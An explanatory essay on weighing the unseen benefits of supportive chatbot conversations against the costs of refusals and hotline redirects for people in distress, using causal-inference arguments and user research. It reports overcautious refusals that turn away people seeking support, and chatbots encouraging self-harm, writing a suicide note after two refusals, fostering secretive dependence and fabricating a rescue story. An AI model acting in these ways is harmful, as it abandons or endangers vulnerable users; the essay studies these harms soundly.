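# Measuring the unseen benefits of supportive AI conversations and the costs of refusals and hotline redirects

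## How chatbots respond to people in distress, and what there is to measure

People increasingly talk about loneliness, depression and thoughts of suicide with general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, although these were not designed as mental health services. Each developer therefore needs a response policy, which is a rule for how the chatbot answers a given kind of message. The developer either trains this rule into the model or gives it to the model as written instructions. A policy can have the chatbot talk with the person about what is wrong, decline to do so, or give the number of a crisis line and stop. Legislators have begun to set part of the policy. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol.

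People mostly give practical reasons for confiding in a chatbot. Samaritans (2026), a British helpline charity, cites instant access and a sense of privacy, and reports that in 2025 more than half a million people waiting for talking therapies on the National Health Service never reached the front of the queue. Lack of care is only part of the explanation. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and the reason they gave most often was that they didn't want to burden other people. Samaritans also warns that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm or suicide, and that people have died after following a chatbot's advice.

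### What a reply can do

In *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit partnership of companies, universities and civil-society groups, grouped company practice in June 2026 into six common types of "intervention". These include crisis-hotline referrals and grounding, a technique in which people steady themselves by attending to what they can see, touch and hear. The six types describe tools that companies deploy. Understanding how a reply affects the person reading it also requires looking at the moves within the reply, which can contain several.

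The chatbot can engage with the problem by reflecting back what the person wrote, asking what happened and suggesting a next step. A reply that does this is a supportive conversation, whether or not it also names outside help. The chatbot can also ask about safety. Crisis services teach lay people a version of this called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer". A volunteer "gatekeeper" asks directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and then tells them where to find it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a Partnership on AI workshop, includes a suggestion from one person consulted for it that chatbots might act as gatekeepers rather than therapists.

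Connecting the person directly to a human is the rarest response. Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when one helper connects a patient directly to the next and passes on what the patient has already said, and a "cold" referral when the patient is only given a phone number. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly to human support or reported such a case to the police. OpenAI had said it chose not to involve the police because the conversations are private. In May, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers find cause for concern. The feature is optional and falls short of a warm handoff to a crisis counselor.

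Developers combine these moves differently. According to the primer, Google's stated approach for Gemini in early 2026 was to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation when a message very probably concerned self-harm or suicide. OpenAI described empathic replies and grounding exercises alongside hotline access. Anthropic ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and display a crisis banner. Meta offered a safety filter to outside developers who build on its Llama models and let them decide whether to switch it on. Chatbots' replies don't always match the written policies, however. One Gemini reply that Saltz and Leibowicz collected that February, to a question about self-injury, offers several coping exercises before it lists any crisis service.

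### Refusal, referral and hotline redirect

A refusal is a reply that declines to engage with what the person asked or disclosed. A chatbot can refuse openly or without saying so, for instance by changing the subject.

A referral is any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts even a passing remark that a crisis line is always there as a referral, along with advice to see a doctor, talk to a relative, confide in a teacher or simply not be alone. The study separately records whether the chatbot names a specific service or only advises getting help.

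A hotline redirect is a narrower response, a referral to a crisis line that replaces further conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz call the abrupt form a "hard stop". *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes hotline referral as technology companies' usual response to a mental health crisis, which it defines as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope.

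An invented example shows the difference. Late one evening, someone tells a chatbot that they have lost their job, that they are a dead weight on their family, and that everyone would be better off without them. The table gives three possible replies (988 is the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline number).

| Reply (invented) | Takes up what the person disclosed? | Points to outside help? | Kind of reply |
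|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not able to discuss this topic. Is there something else I can help with?" | No | No | Refusal |
| "I can't help with this. Please call or text 988." | No | Yes | Hotline redirect |
| "That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about ending your life tonight? If you are, call or text 988 now, and I can help you work out what to say. If not, tell me what happened today." | Yes | Yes | Supportive conversation with a referral |

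The second and third replies contain the same phone number, so a researcher who counted only whether a chatbot "provided crisis resources" would score them alike, even though the second ends the exchange and the third asks the question a trained gatekeeper would ask. The second reply is in effect a refusal, but it has a separate name because the number may do some good that a bare refusal cannot.

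A single chatbot reply can combine several kinds of support. A sample in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) answers a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply disputes the belief, offers grounding steps, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor, gives the 988 number, and then asks which part feels most frightening. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 evaluation for which four licensed mental health professionals listed the separate parts of a safe reply: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource, and inviting them to keep talking. A hotline redirect can do the first four without inviting the person to keep talking.

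Some replies are harder to classify. When a user asks for dangerous information, a chatbot can withhold it and still respond to the user's distress. In one reply in the primer, ChatGPT declined to describe ways of self-injury, but asked whether the user was safe and what was making the day so hard. Calling this simply a refusal would leave out how ChatGPT responded to the person. Crisis banners cause a different problem because the product displays them next to the conversation. A researcher who reads only the model's text will miss a referral that the user saw.

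### How many people this concerns

Most discussions start from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at an estimated 800 million at the time, which would mean about 1.2 million people a week have such conversations. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

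OpenAI explains that both numbers are uncertain because conversations of this kind are so rare that a detector sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag many harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,500 of every million users truly show such signs, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so a raw count would put the share near 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate, so outsiders cannot correct for these mistakes. The company warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. Counting only explicit indicators also misses people who just hint at a plan, which makes the estimate too low.

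There is no obvious newer estimate, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15% in November 2026. ChatGPT's audience had grown by then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, that would mean more than 1.35 million people a week on ChatGPT alone.

Independent counts have to rely on public data, and they depend heavily on what the researchers decide to count. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. An expansive definition,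 which included any conversation that touched on mental health even peripherally, gave 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

The classifier also made mistakes. Two human reviewers labeled a random sample of 370 conversations, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. About a third of the sampled conversations that the classifier had marked as mental health related turned out not to be. The narrow confidence intervals around the two percentages account only for sampling error and leave out these misclassifications. Although the abstract refers to adolescents, the methods describe no selection by age, so the percentages are best read as describing the users of that collection in general.

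The 0.21% and OpenAI's 0.15% measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that they agree. OpenAI counted users over a week and looked for suicidal planning or intent, while McBain and colleagues counted conversations and looked for people seeking help with any psychological problem. The researchers propose reporting three tiers separately: crisis conversations, clinically framed requests for help, and the much larger body of talk about feelings and relationships.

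Surveys produce far higher numbers, because a question about lifetime use counts anyone who has ever tried it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The team's survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. Few of these young people will have been in a crisis, but people in this group may tell a chatbot about a crisis before they tell anyone else.

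### Two quantities out of sight

Suppose a change in response policy altered the outcome for one in every 10,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate. That would be 120 people a week, scattered across the world, and no clinic or coroner would see a pattern. We would need to know two quantities to judge whether the change was for the better.

The benefit of support is the harm that a supportive conversation prevents or the relief it brings. The refusal cost is the harm or lost benefit to a person from a refusal or redirect, compared with the best reply the chatbot could have given. If the best available reply is itself a refusal, the refusal cost is zero. Both quantities depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person under a different reply or policy. In the invented example, the person who gets the bare refusal might ring a sister and lose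 nothing by it. Another person might get the same refusal, close the laptop and tell nobody, and the transcript would be identical.

Families and doctors are not well placed to fill the gap either. In the survey of young Americans by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one about it. A parent who does not know about the conversation cannot attribute an improvement to it, or connect a bad night with the chatbot turning their child away.

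Researchers study these quantities in four main ways. In a randomized trial, they assign people by chance to different conditions, such as a supportive chatbot or a waiting list, and compare how the groups fare. Because the groups start out alike, a later difference beyond what luck would produce shows the chatbot's effect relative to the comparator, which is whatever the other group received. In a natural experiment, researchers use a change they did not make, such as an outage or a new law, that affects some people and not others. This can cover far more people than any trial, but the inference holds only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same course. In a survey, researchers ask people what they did and how they judge the result. Respondents can describe experiences that appear in no company's logs, but they can only guess what a different reply would have done for them,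 and surveys miss people who have died. In an audit, researchers send a chatbot prepared messages, or collect real transcripts, and score the replies against a checklist or expert judgment. The score is a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters, because it rates the chatbot's reply and does not measure what happened to the person who read it.

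## Prevented harm and why it leaves no record

A supportive conversation prevents harm when a person stays safe but would have come to harm if the chatbot had replied differently. This definition compares two outcomes for the same person, only one of which ever happens. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, usually using drugs or teaching methods as examples, and their notation applies to chatbots with little change.

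### Two outcomes for each person

The invented user from the previous section has lost a job and feels like a dead weight on the family. Suppose the chatbot can answer with either a supportive conversation or a hotline redirect, and "harm" means a suicide attempt within the following year. Y(support) is 1 if this person would attempt suicide in that year after the supportive conversation, and 0 if not. Y(redirect) is defined the same way for the redirect. Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes. The effect of support on this person is Y(support) − Y(redirect), which is −1 if support prevents an attempt, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if the choice of reply makes no difference.

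In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) set out this model, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin, and named the obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. If the chatbot offers support, someone may eventually learn Y(support), but Y(redirect) never happens, so even a complete chat log or hospital file could not contain it.

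Holland also stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. We can't say definitively whether a chatbot helped someone until we name the alternative. A conversation might prevent a suicide attempt that would have followed a hotline redirect, but make no difference if the person would otherwise have had a long phone call with their sister.

He describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between tests. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is sure the switch caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption isn't safe for a person in distress, who is not in the same state the next evening and may have been changed by the first conversation. The other way is to give up on measuring the effect on any one person and compare averages across groups, as a randomized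 trial does.

With two replies and two possible outcomes, there are four types of person:

| Type of person | Outcome after a redirect | Outcome after support |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by support | Harmed | Safe |
| Harmed by support | Safe | Harmed |
| Harmed either way | Harmed | Harmed |
| Safe either way | Safe | Safe |

Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, divides people into four types, called benefited, harmed, doomed and immune. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, a paper on causation in epidemiology, traces a similar classification to a 1986 article by Greenland and Robins. Each outcome we observe fits two of the types. Someone who is safe after a supportive conversation may have been saved by it (benefited) or may have been safe either way (immune). Someone who comes to harm after one may have been harmed by it (harmed) or may have been harmed either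 way (doomed).

### What a perfect trial can count

Imagine a trial with no flaws. It is enormous, assigns people to support or redirect by chance, and loses track of nobody. Let *s* be the share of people saved by support, *h* the share harmed by support, and *e* the share harmed either way. The people who come to harm in the redirect group are those whom support would have saved and those harmed either way, so the risk there is p0 = *s* + *e*. In the support group the risk is p1 = *h* + *e*. Subtracting one from the other removes *e*:

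p0 − p1 = *s* − *h*

The trial therefore measures the share saved minus the share harmed, which is the net effect, and does not reveal either share separately.

It does limit them. The share saved cannot be smaller than the net effect, or smaller than zero. It cannot be larger than p0, because everyone whom support saves would have come to harm under a redirect. Nor can it be larger than 1 − p1, because everyone whom support saves is safe under support. Together these give

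max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ *s* ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

and the share harmed by support is whatever *s* turns out to be, minus the net effect.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, take 100,000 people, a risk of 3.0% under redirect and a risk of 2.5% under support. A redirect policy would lead to 3,000 harms and a support policy to 2,500, so support comes out ahead by 500. The number saved can be anything from 500 to 3,000, and the number harmed by support anything from 0 to 2,500. Here are three populations that would all produce this trial result:

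| Type of person (illustrative) | Fewest saved | In between | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by support | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Harmed by support | 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmed either way | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Safe either way | 97,000 | 96,000 | 94,500 |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this uncertainty. Even unlimited data determine what he calls the "fraction negatively affected" only in special cases, essentially where the outcome of one of the two options is certain for each kind of person. Otherwise the data can only narrow the fraction to a range.

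People often narrow the range to a single number without noticing, by assuming the treatment never harms anyone. If *h* is zero, the net effect equals the share saved, so exactly 500 people would be saved in the illustrative trial. This assumption is hard to defend for chatbots, since Samaritans and others have reported deaths after a chatbot encouraged suicide.

Knowing more about the people in the trial can narrow the range. Kallus works out the limits separately for each kind of person and then adds them up. Suppose half of the 100,000 people live alone and half live with family. Among those living alone, the risk is 5.0% under redirect and 3.0% under support. Among those living with family, it is 1.0% under redirect and 2.0% under support, perhaps because some of them confide in the chatbot when they would otherwise have told a relative. The overall risks are still 3.0% and 2.5%. But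 support leads to 1,000 fewer harms among those living alone and 500 more among those living with family, so it must have saved at least 1,000 people and harmed at least 500. The upper limits do not change.

Kallus tried this on a real experiment in which unemployed people in France received standard benefits, public job counseling or private job counseling. He considered switching people from the private to the public service, which on average slightly raised their chance of finding work within six months. Without background information about the participants, the results were consistent with the switch harming nobody. With that information, the lowest possible share harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would have found work with the private service but not with the public one, although nobody could say who they were.

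Data on what happens to people who choose for themselves can also narrow the range. Peña works through an invented drug trial in which 76% of treated patients and 31% of untreated patients recover. Based on the trial alone, the share who benefit from the drug could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Adding data on patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug lowers the upper limit to 61%. If an outside study then shows that at most a quarter of patients would recover either way, the lower limit rises to 51%. A chatbot developer's logs could serve the same purpose as the data on patients' own choices if someone could link them to what later happened to the users.

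### Whether the number saved matters

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against judging treatments by how many individuals each one harms, because this method can rank three treatments in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can go untreated or take a strong or a weak antibiotic, and outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects). At least half of the patients do better on the strong antibiotic than untreated, and at least half do better on the weak antibiotic than on the strong one, yet at least two thirds do better untreated than on the weak one. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new one seemed to help at least as many patients as it harmed would end up prescribing the weak antibiotic, which harms more patients than it helps compared with no treatment. The average outcome is 3.5 in all three cases.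 They recommend comparing average outcomes instead, with each outcome weighted by how good or bad it is, which always produces a consistent order.

Their circle can arise only with at least three options and more than two grades of outcome. It cannot arise in the example of 100,000 people, where everyone is either harmed or safe, because the number saved minus the number harmed is just the difference in risk. But real response policies meet both conditions, since a developer can choose among refusal, redirect and several kinds of support, and the results range from relief through lasting despair to death.

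The net effect is therefore a sound guide for choosing between two fixed policies, even if the split stays hidden. Kallus would reply that a change with no average effect may still hurt many people, and so should not be called harmless. The split also affects what a developer should do next. In the population with the fewest saved, support harms nobody, so giving it to everyone prevents as much harm as these two replies can. In the population with the most saved, support prevents 3,000 harms and causes 2,500. A developer who could identify in advance the people who would do worse with support, and gave only them the redirect, would avoid all 2,500.

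### When a death follows a conversation

The same reasoning applies to a single death. If someone dies by suicide after talking with a chatbot, we don't know what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. With hundreds of millions of users, many such deaths would occur even if chatbots had no effect.

The global suicide rate allows a rough estimate of how many ChatGPT users die by suicide. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts the number of suicides worldwide in 2021 at 727,000. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (International Association for Suicide Prevention, 2025) gives the matching age-adjusted rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* separately estimates 746,000 deaths and a rate of 9.0. If ChatGPT's estimated 800 million weekly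 users in late 2025 died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, 72,000 of them would die each year, or about 1,400 a week.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave nearly the same figure in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. According to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, he said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, which makes 1,500 a week, "assuming this is right". This is the same calculation with rounder numbers, as the WHO total is about 14,000 a week. Altman did not take the figure from OpenAI's records of conversations. He then said that these people "probably talked about it" with ChatGPT, and Fortune (2025) reported the number as people who may have spoken to the system and then killed themselves anyway. The calculation doesn't support that inference, because it counts everyone who uses ChatGPT,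 including people who use it only for unrelated things such as recipes.

OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations showing possible suicidal planning or intent. At the world average suicide rate, about two of them would die by suicide within a week of the conversation. Their real risk must be well above average. If it were fifty times the average, a number assumed here for illustration, we would expect about 100 deaths a week even if the chatbot contributed to none of them.

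Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker and researcher at the University of Denver, compares chatbots with human helpers in *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). She cites a study in which roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the week before. Almost 50,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, so 10% would be nearly 5,000 people a year. She notes that these deaths alone do not show that the therapists did anything wrong. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes a similar point about diaries and search engines, which people also use shortly before suicide.

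The figure of 1,400, however, comes from assuming that ChatGPT makes no difference, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. If ChatGPT caused 50 deaths a week and prevented 150, the total among its users would be about 1,300, and nobody would notice, because no public register counts deaths by which chatbot a person used. Even a register might not help much, because the expected total is uncertain. The second world estimate has an uncertainty range of 692,000 to 800,000 deaths a year, which for a tenth of the world's people is a spread of about 200 deaths a week. User numbers have also grown, and suicide rates differ between regions and age groups, so the expected total could easily be off by several hundred.

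A transcript can show things that a calculation about populations cannot. PolitiFact quotes a message that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died seven months later and whose parents are suing OpenAI. ChatGPT told him it had seen his darkest thoughts and ended, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." A reader doesn't need base rates to judge whether such a message might draw a teenager away from other people.

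The transcript can establish that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is different from showing that the person would otherwise have lived. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* makes this distinction for diseases. An exposure can be part of the process that made someone ill, even if another process would have made the same person ill by the end of the study. Such a person is "harmed either way" in the table of four types. Someone who encourages a suicide has done something wrong whether or not the person would have died anyway. The later discussion of liability covers how the law treats this distinction.

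### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows both limits. She was a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry.

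The family found this out by accident. Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, had already gone through her daughter's text messages, search history and journals, according to WKBW, a television station in Buffalo. Reiley told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, in *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, that about six months after the death, Sophie's best friend asked to look for one more thing on Sophie's laptop and found the chats. They filled nearly 1,800 pages.

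The pages contain both good and bad replies. WKBW reports that Sophie instructed ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals or outside resources, but it still urged her to see a therapist, make a safety plan and call 988. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked. In her essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), Reiley grants that the chatbot "said many of the right things" and writes that "Harry didn't kill Sophie". But she argues that it catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst from everyone else.

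Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot more of Sophie's distress would probably have spilled over to her friend, her therapist or her parents, and that "she might be alive today". Her claim compares what happened with a potential outcome in which Sophie had no chatbot to confide in. The 1,800-page transcript can't confirm it, because Sophie might otherwise have told nobody. Techdirt mentions a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month, so people often hide it from others with or without a chatbot. Still, Reiley describes how a kind and mostly correct conversation could do harm, by taking the place of a conversation with a person who could have stepped in.

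### Does visibility make policy too cautious?

The missing records are the basis of an argument about response policy, which runs as follows:

1. Supportive conversations prevent some harm, and refusals and redirects cause some.
2. People can see harm that follows a supportive conversation. They cannot see harm that a conversation prevented, or harm that a refusal caused.
3. Developers, legislators and courts respond to the harm they can see.
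4. Refusing and redirecting more often reduces the harm they can see.
5. They will therefore settle on more refusals and redirects than they would choose if they could see everything.

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat used this reasoning in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, in which a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window. Onlookers console themselves that the repair gives a glazier work, but they overlook the shoes or book the shopkeeper would have bought with the same money. Critics of drug regulators apply this reasoning to medicine. A regulator can err by approving a drug that harms patients or by holding back one that would have saved them. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and their families can complain, while patients who needed the delayed drug simply die of their disease. The critics conclude that regulators are slower than they should be.

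The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug awaiting approval has usually been through trials, so critics can multiply the measured benefit by the months of delay. A chatbot's response policy seldom has a measured benefit, and an invisible benefit looks the same as no benefit. If the illustrative trial had found 3,000 harms in both groups, the number of people saved by support could have been anything from 0 to 3,000.

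Some people report that AI saved their lives. Freedenthal collects several accounts, including an essay by a woman who showed ChatGPT her suicide letter and was talked out of acting on it. The woman asks whether AI is quietly saving far more lives than it takes. Accounts like hers, which a later section considers as data, make it reasonable to believe that the number saved is above zero, but they cannot show how large it is. She cannot know what would have happened without the conversation. Freedenthal also notes that one viral story, about ChatGPT rescuing someone from a supposed heart attack, was a hoax that ChatGPT had written.

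The claim that harm is easy to see is even weaker. If the friend had not opened the laptop, Sophie Rottenberg's death would never have appeared in discussions of chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Laura Reiley* page lists the case under August 18, 2025, the date of the essay, half a year after Rottenberg died. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023, and she is careful to say "linked to" rather than "caused by". Nobody knows how many other families never looked, or looked and chose not to speak. In one respect harm is harder to see than benefit, because only people who survive a crisis can describe how a chatbot affected them. Altman said in the Carlson interview that he hears "all day" about lives that ChatGPT has saved.

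Harm from what a chatbot said is usually easier to see than harm from what it left out. If a chatbot encourages someone who then dies by suicide, a journalist can quote the transcript. A hotline redirect looks responsible even if the person later dies and a longer conversation would have kept them alive. Omissions do sometimes get noticed, as when the specialists NPR consulted about Rottenberg's chats faulted ChatGPT largely for what it failed to do, such as explore why she would not tell her therapist.

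Their criticism also applies to how institutions respond to visible harm. After the lawsuits and deaths of 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction. This is the response their argument would lead us to expect. But Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and asked when they came and what had set them off. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wanted a trained human to be able to join the conversation, and neither she nor Whiteside was asking for the chatbot to say less.

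Refusing more often should reduce the number of damaging sentences in transcripts, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of deaths. Freedenthal worries that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and leaves people feeling rejected. Developers also have a commercial reason to favor longer conversations and more agreeable replies, because chatbot companies' business model, as Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR, depends on holding users' attention for as long as possible. This works against the pressure to refuse, which comes from fear of bad publicity. The visibility argument accounts only for the fear of publicity, so it can't establish whether chatbots end up too cautious or not cautious enough.

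## What a refusal can cost, and when it protects

A chatbot's refusal can harm the user in several ways. Suppose the chatbot tells the invented user who has lost a job and feels like a dead weight on the family that it cannot discuss this topic. The user misses a conversation that might have helped, and the refusal itself may hurt. The user may then say less to the next person who asks, or take the same message to a forum or chatbot that handles it worse. If the user was partway through a useful exercise, such as writing down a harsh thought and testing it against the facts, the refusal also cuts it short.

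Each part of the refusal cost calls for a different measurement:

| Part of the cost | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Help forgone | Compare how people fare after a refusal and after a better reply | Ratings of the replies themselves |
| Distress at being turned away | Ask people how they feel before and after a refusal | Ratings of written scenarios, and interviews |
| Less disclosure later | Follow what people tell others in the weeks afterward | An analogy with human therapy |
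| A move to worse sources | Follow where people go next | One interviewee's account |
| Disruption of a helpful exercise | Compare patients' progress with and without the interruption | Ratings of replies by language models |

Researchers have measured AI replies, and people's opinions of them, far more than the effects on the people who received them. The harms of a refusal also can't simply be added together. Distress at a refusal may be why someone later says less, so counting both in full would count some harm twice. A user who leaves the chat and calls a sister has moved to a better source of support, which is a gain.

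Developers already use benchmarks such as XSTest to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. Models often decline these prompts because of an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The benchmarks count refusals but don't measure their effects. Suppose two chatbots each decline 20 of 1,000 harmless messages, but one declines programming questions and the other declines messages from people who feel hopeless. Their refusals would do very different amounts of harm despite the identical over-refusal rates. The rate also leaves out justified refusals that are done badly. A chatbot that answers a request for dangerous information with one curt line is right to refuse, but the person still loses out if the best reply would have also asked what was wrong.

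### How people judge refusals

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It argues that people may end up isolated and at greater risk when a chatbot cuts them off in the middle of a therapy-like conversation. Its evidence is users' descriptions of refusals as "unsettling" or as outright rejection. These show that the distress exists, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

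In August 2025, Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). Of these, 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal when seeking support, so the researchers asked all survey respondents to rate written scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral.

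Users rated the refusals 3.64 on average, and professionals rated them 4.07. Across both groups, the average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects (the same day) and 4.07 for long-term effects (days or more). All four averages are close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.92 among users and 1.70 among professionals. Some respondents evidently thought a refusal helped, and others thought it did harm. The gap between users and professionals is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and Tang and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain it. The long-term ratings are predictions about a stranger in a scenario, since nobody followed real people in the weeks after a refusal.

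The researchers' search method probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. They paired the names of 15 products and models with phrases such as "refuse", "guardrails" and "stopped working", and searched five mental health communities on Reddit, along with news reports. Of the 2,791 results, 18 described a relevant refusal, and the researchers condensed these into seven scenarios. People post when something has gone wrong, but someone who felt better after taking a chatbot's advice to call a friend has little reason to write about it, and would not use the word "refuse" anyway. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that they did not set out to estimate how often refusals do harm.

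The interviews are more informative than the averages. Tang and colleagues use them to describe a refusal as an experience with five phases, which begins when people form expectations of the chatbot, before it refuses anything. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking with chatbot characters and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend, so he was angry when it declined to discuss something. In the second phase, the chatbot misjudges what someone wants. An older man remarked that a single drink now tired him more than it had in his youth, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and he began to worry about who might use what he had written.

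The third phase concerns the refusal's wording. Interviewees distinguished "hard" refusals, which state that the chatbot cannot help, from "soft" ones, which steer toward another topic. One woman found hard refusals shaming but still preferred them, because she could tell from them that something she wrote had triggered a safety rule. She found soft refusals harder to spot, since the stock phrases were inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. In the fourth phase, the chatbot recommends outside help. The older man called this "infantilizing", as he already knew that doctors existed. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, though he noted that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The last phase is what people do afterward.

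On this account, the harm a refusal does depends partly on how the product behaved earlier. The same refusal will hurt more from a chatbot that has played a close friend for months than from one that explained its limits at the start. A benchmark of single prompts would give both refusals the same score.

### What people do afterward

The only evidence that refusals send people to worse sources is the account of one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees. She used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as mental health support, and when it kept deflecting her questions about prayer and ritual, she switched to Gemini. She said Gemini could not go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her somehow. Her loss was small, and she moved to another mainstream product with safeguards. Someone who moves to a chatbot without safeguards could lose much more, but Tang and colleagues did not find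 such a case.

The evidence that a refusal discourages later disclosure is an analogy from human care. One professional told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when a helper has to report their suicidal intent, and say that they will not reveal anything again. A human helper can try to repair the relationship afterward, but the professional doubted that an AI could. These clients are reacting to a call to the police, so people would probably react less strongly to a chatbot that only gives them a hotline number. Even a milder reaction could matter a good deal. Among the young Americans surveyed by McBain and colleagues, most of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one about it, so a refusal that discourages them from trying again may close the only channel they were using.

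### Whether better wording helps

Some refusals will happen under any policy, so researchers have tested whether wording makes them easier to accept. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues ran an early experiment on how people react when a language model denies a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than denials that gave information or redirected them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people judged 3,840 replies and preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on.

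Participants in the second experiment preferred partial compliance whether the person asking had a harmless or a malicious motive, so their preference shows which refusals people like, not which ones keep people safe. Both experiments also dealt with requests in general. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may not be asking for information at all, in which case there is no request to partially comply with.

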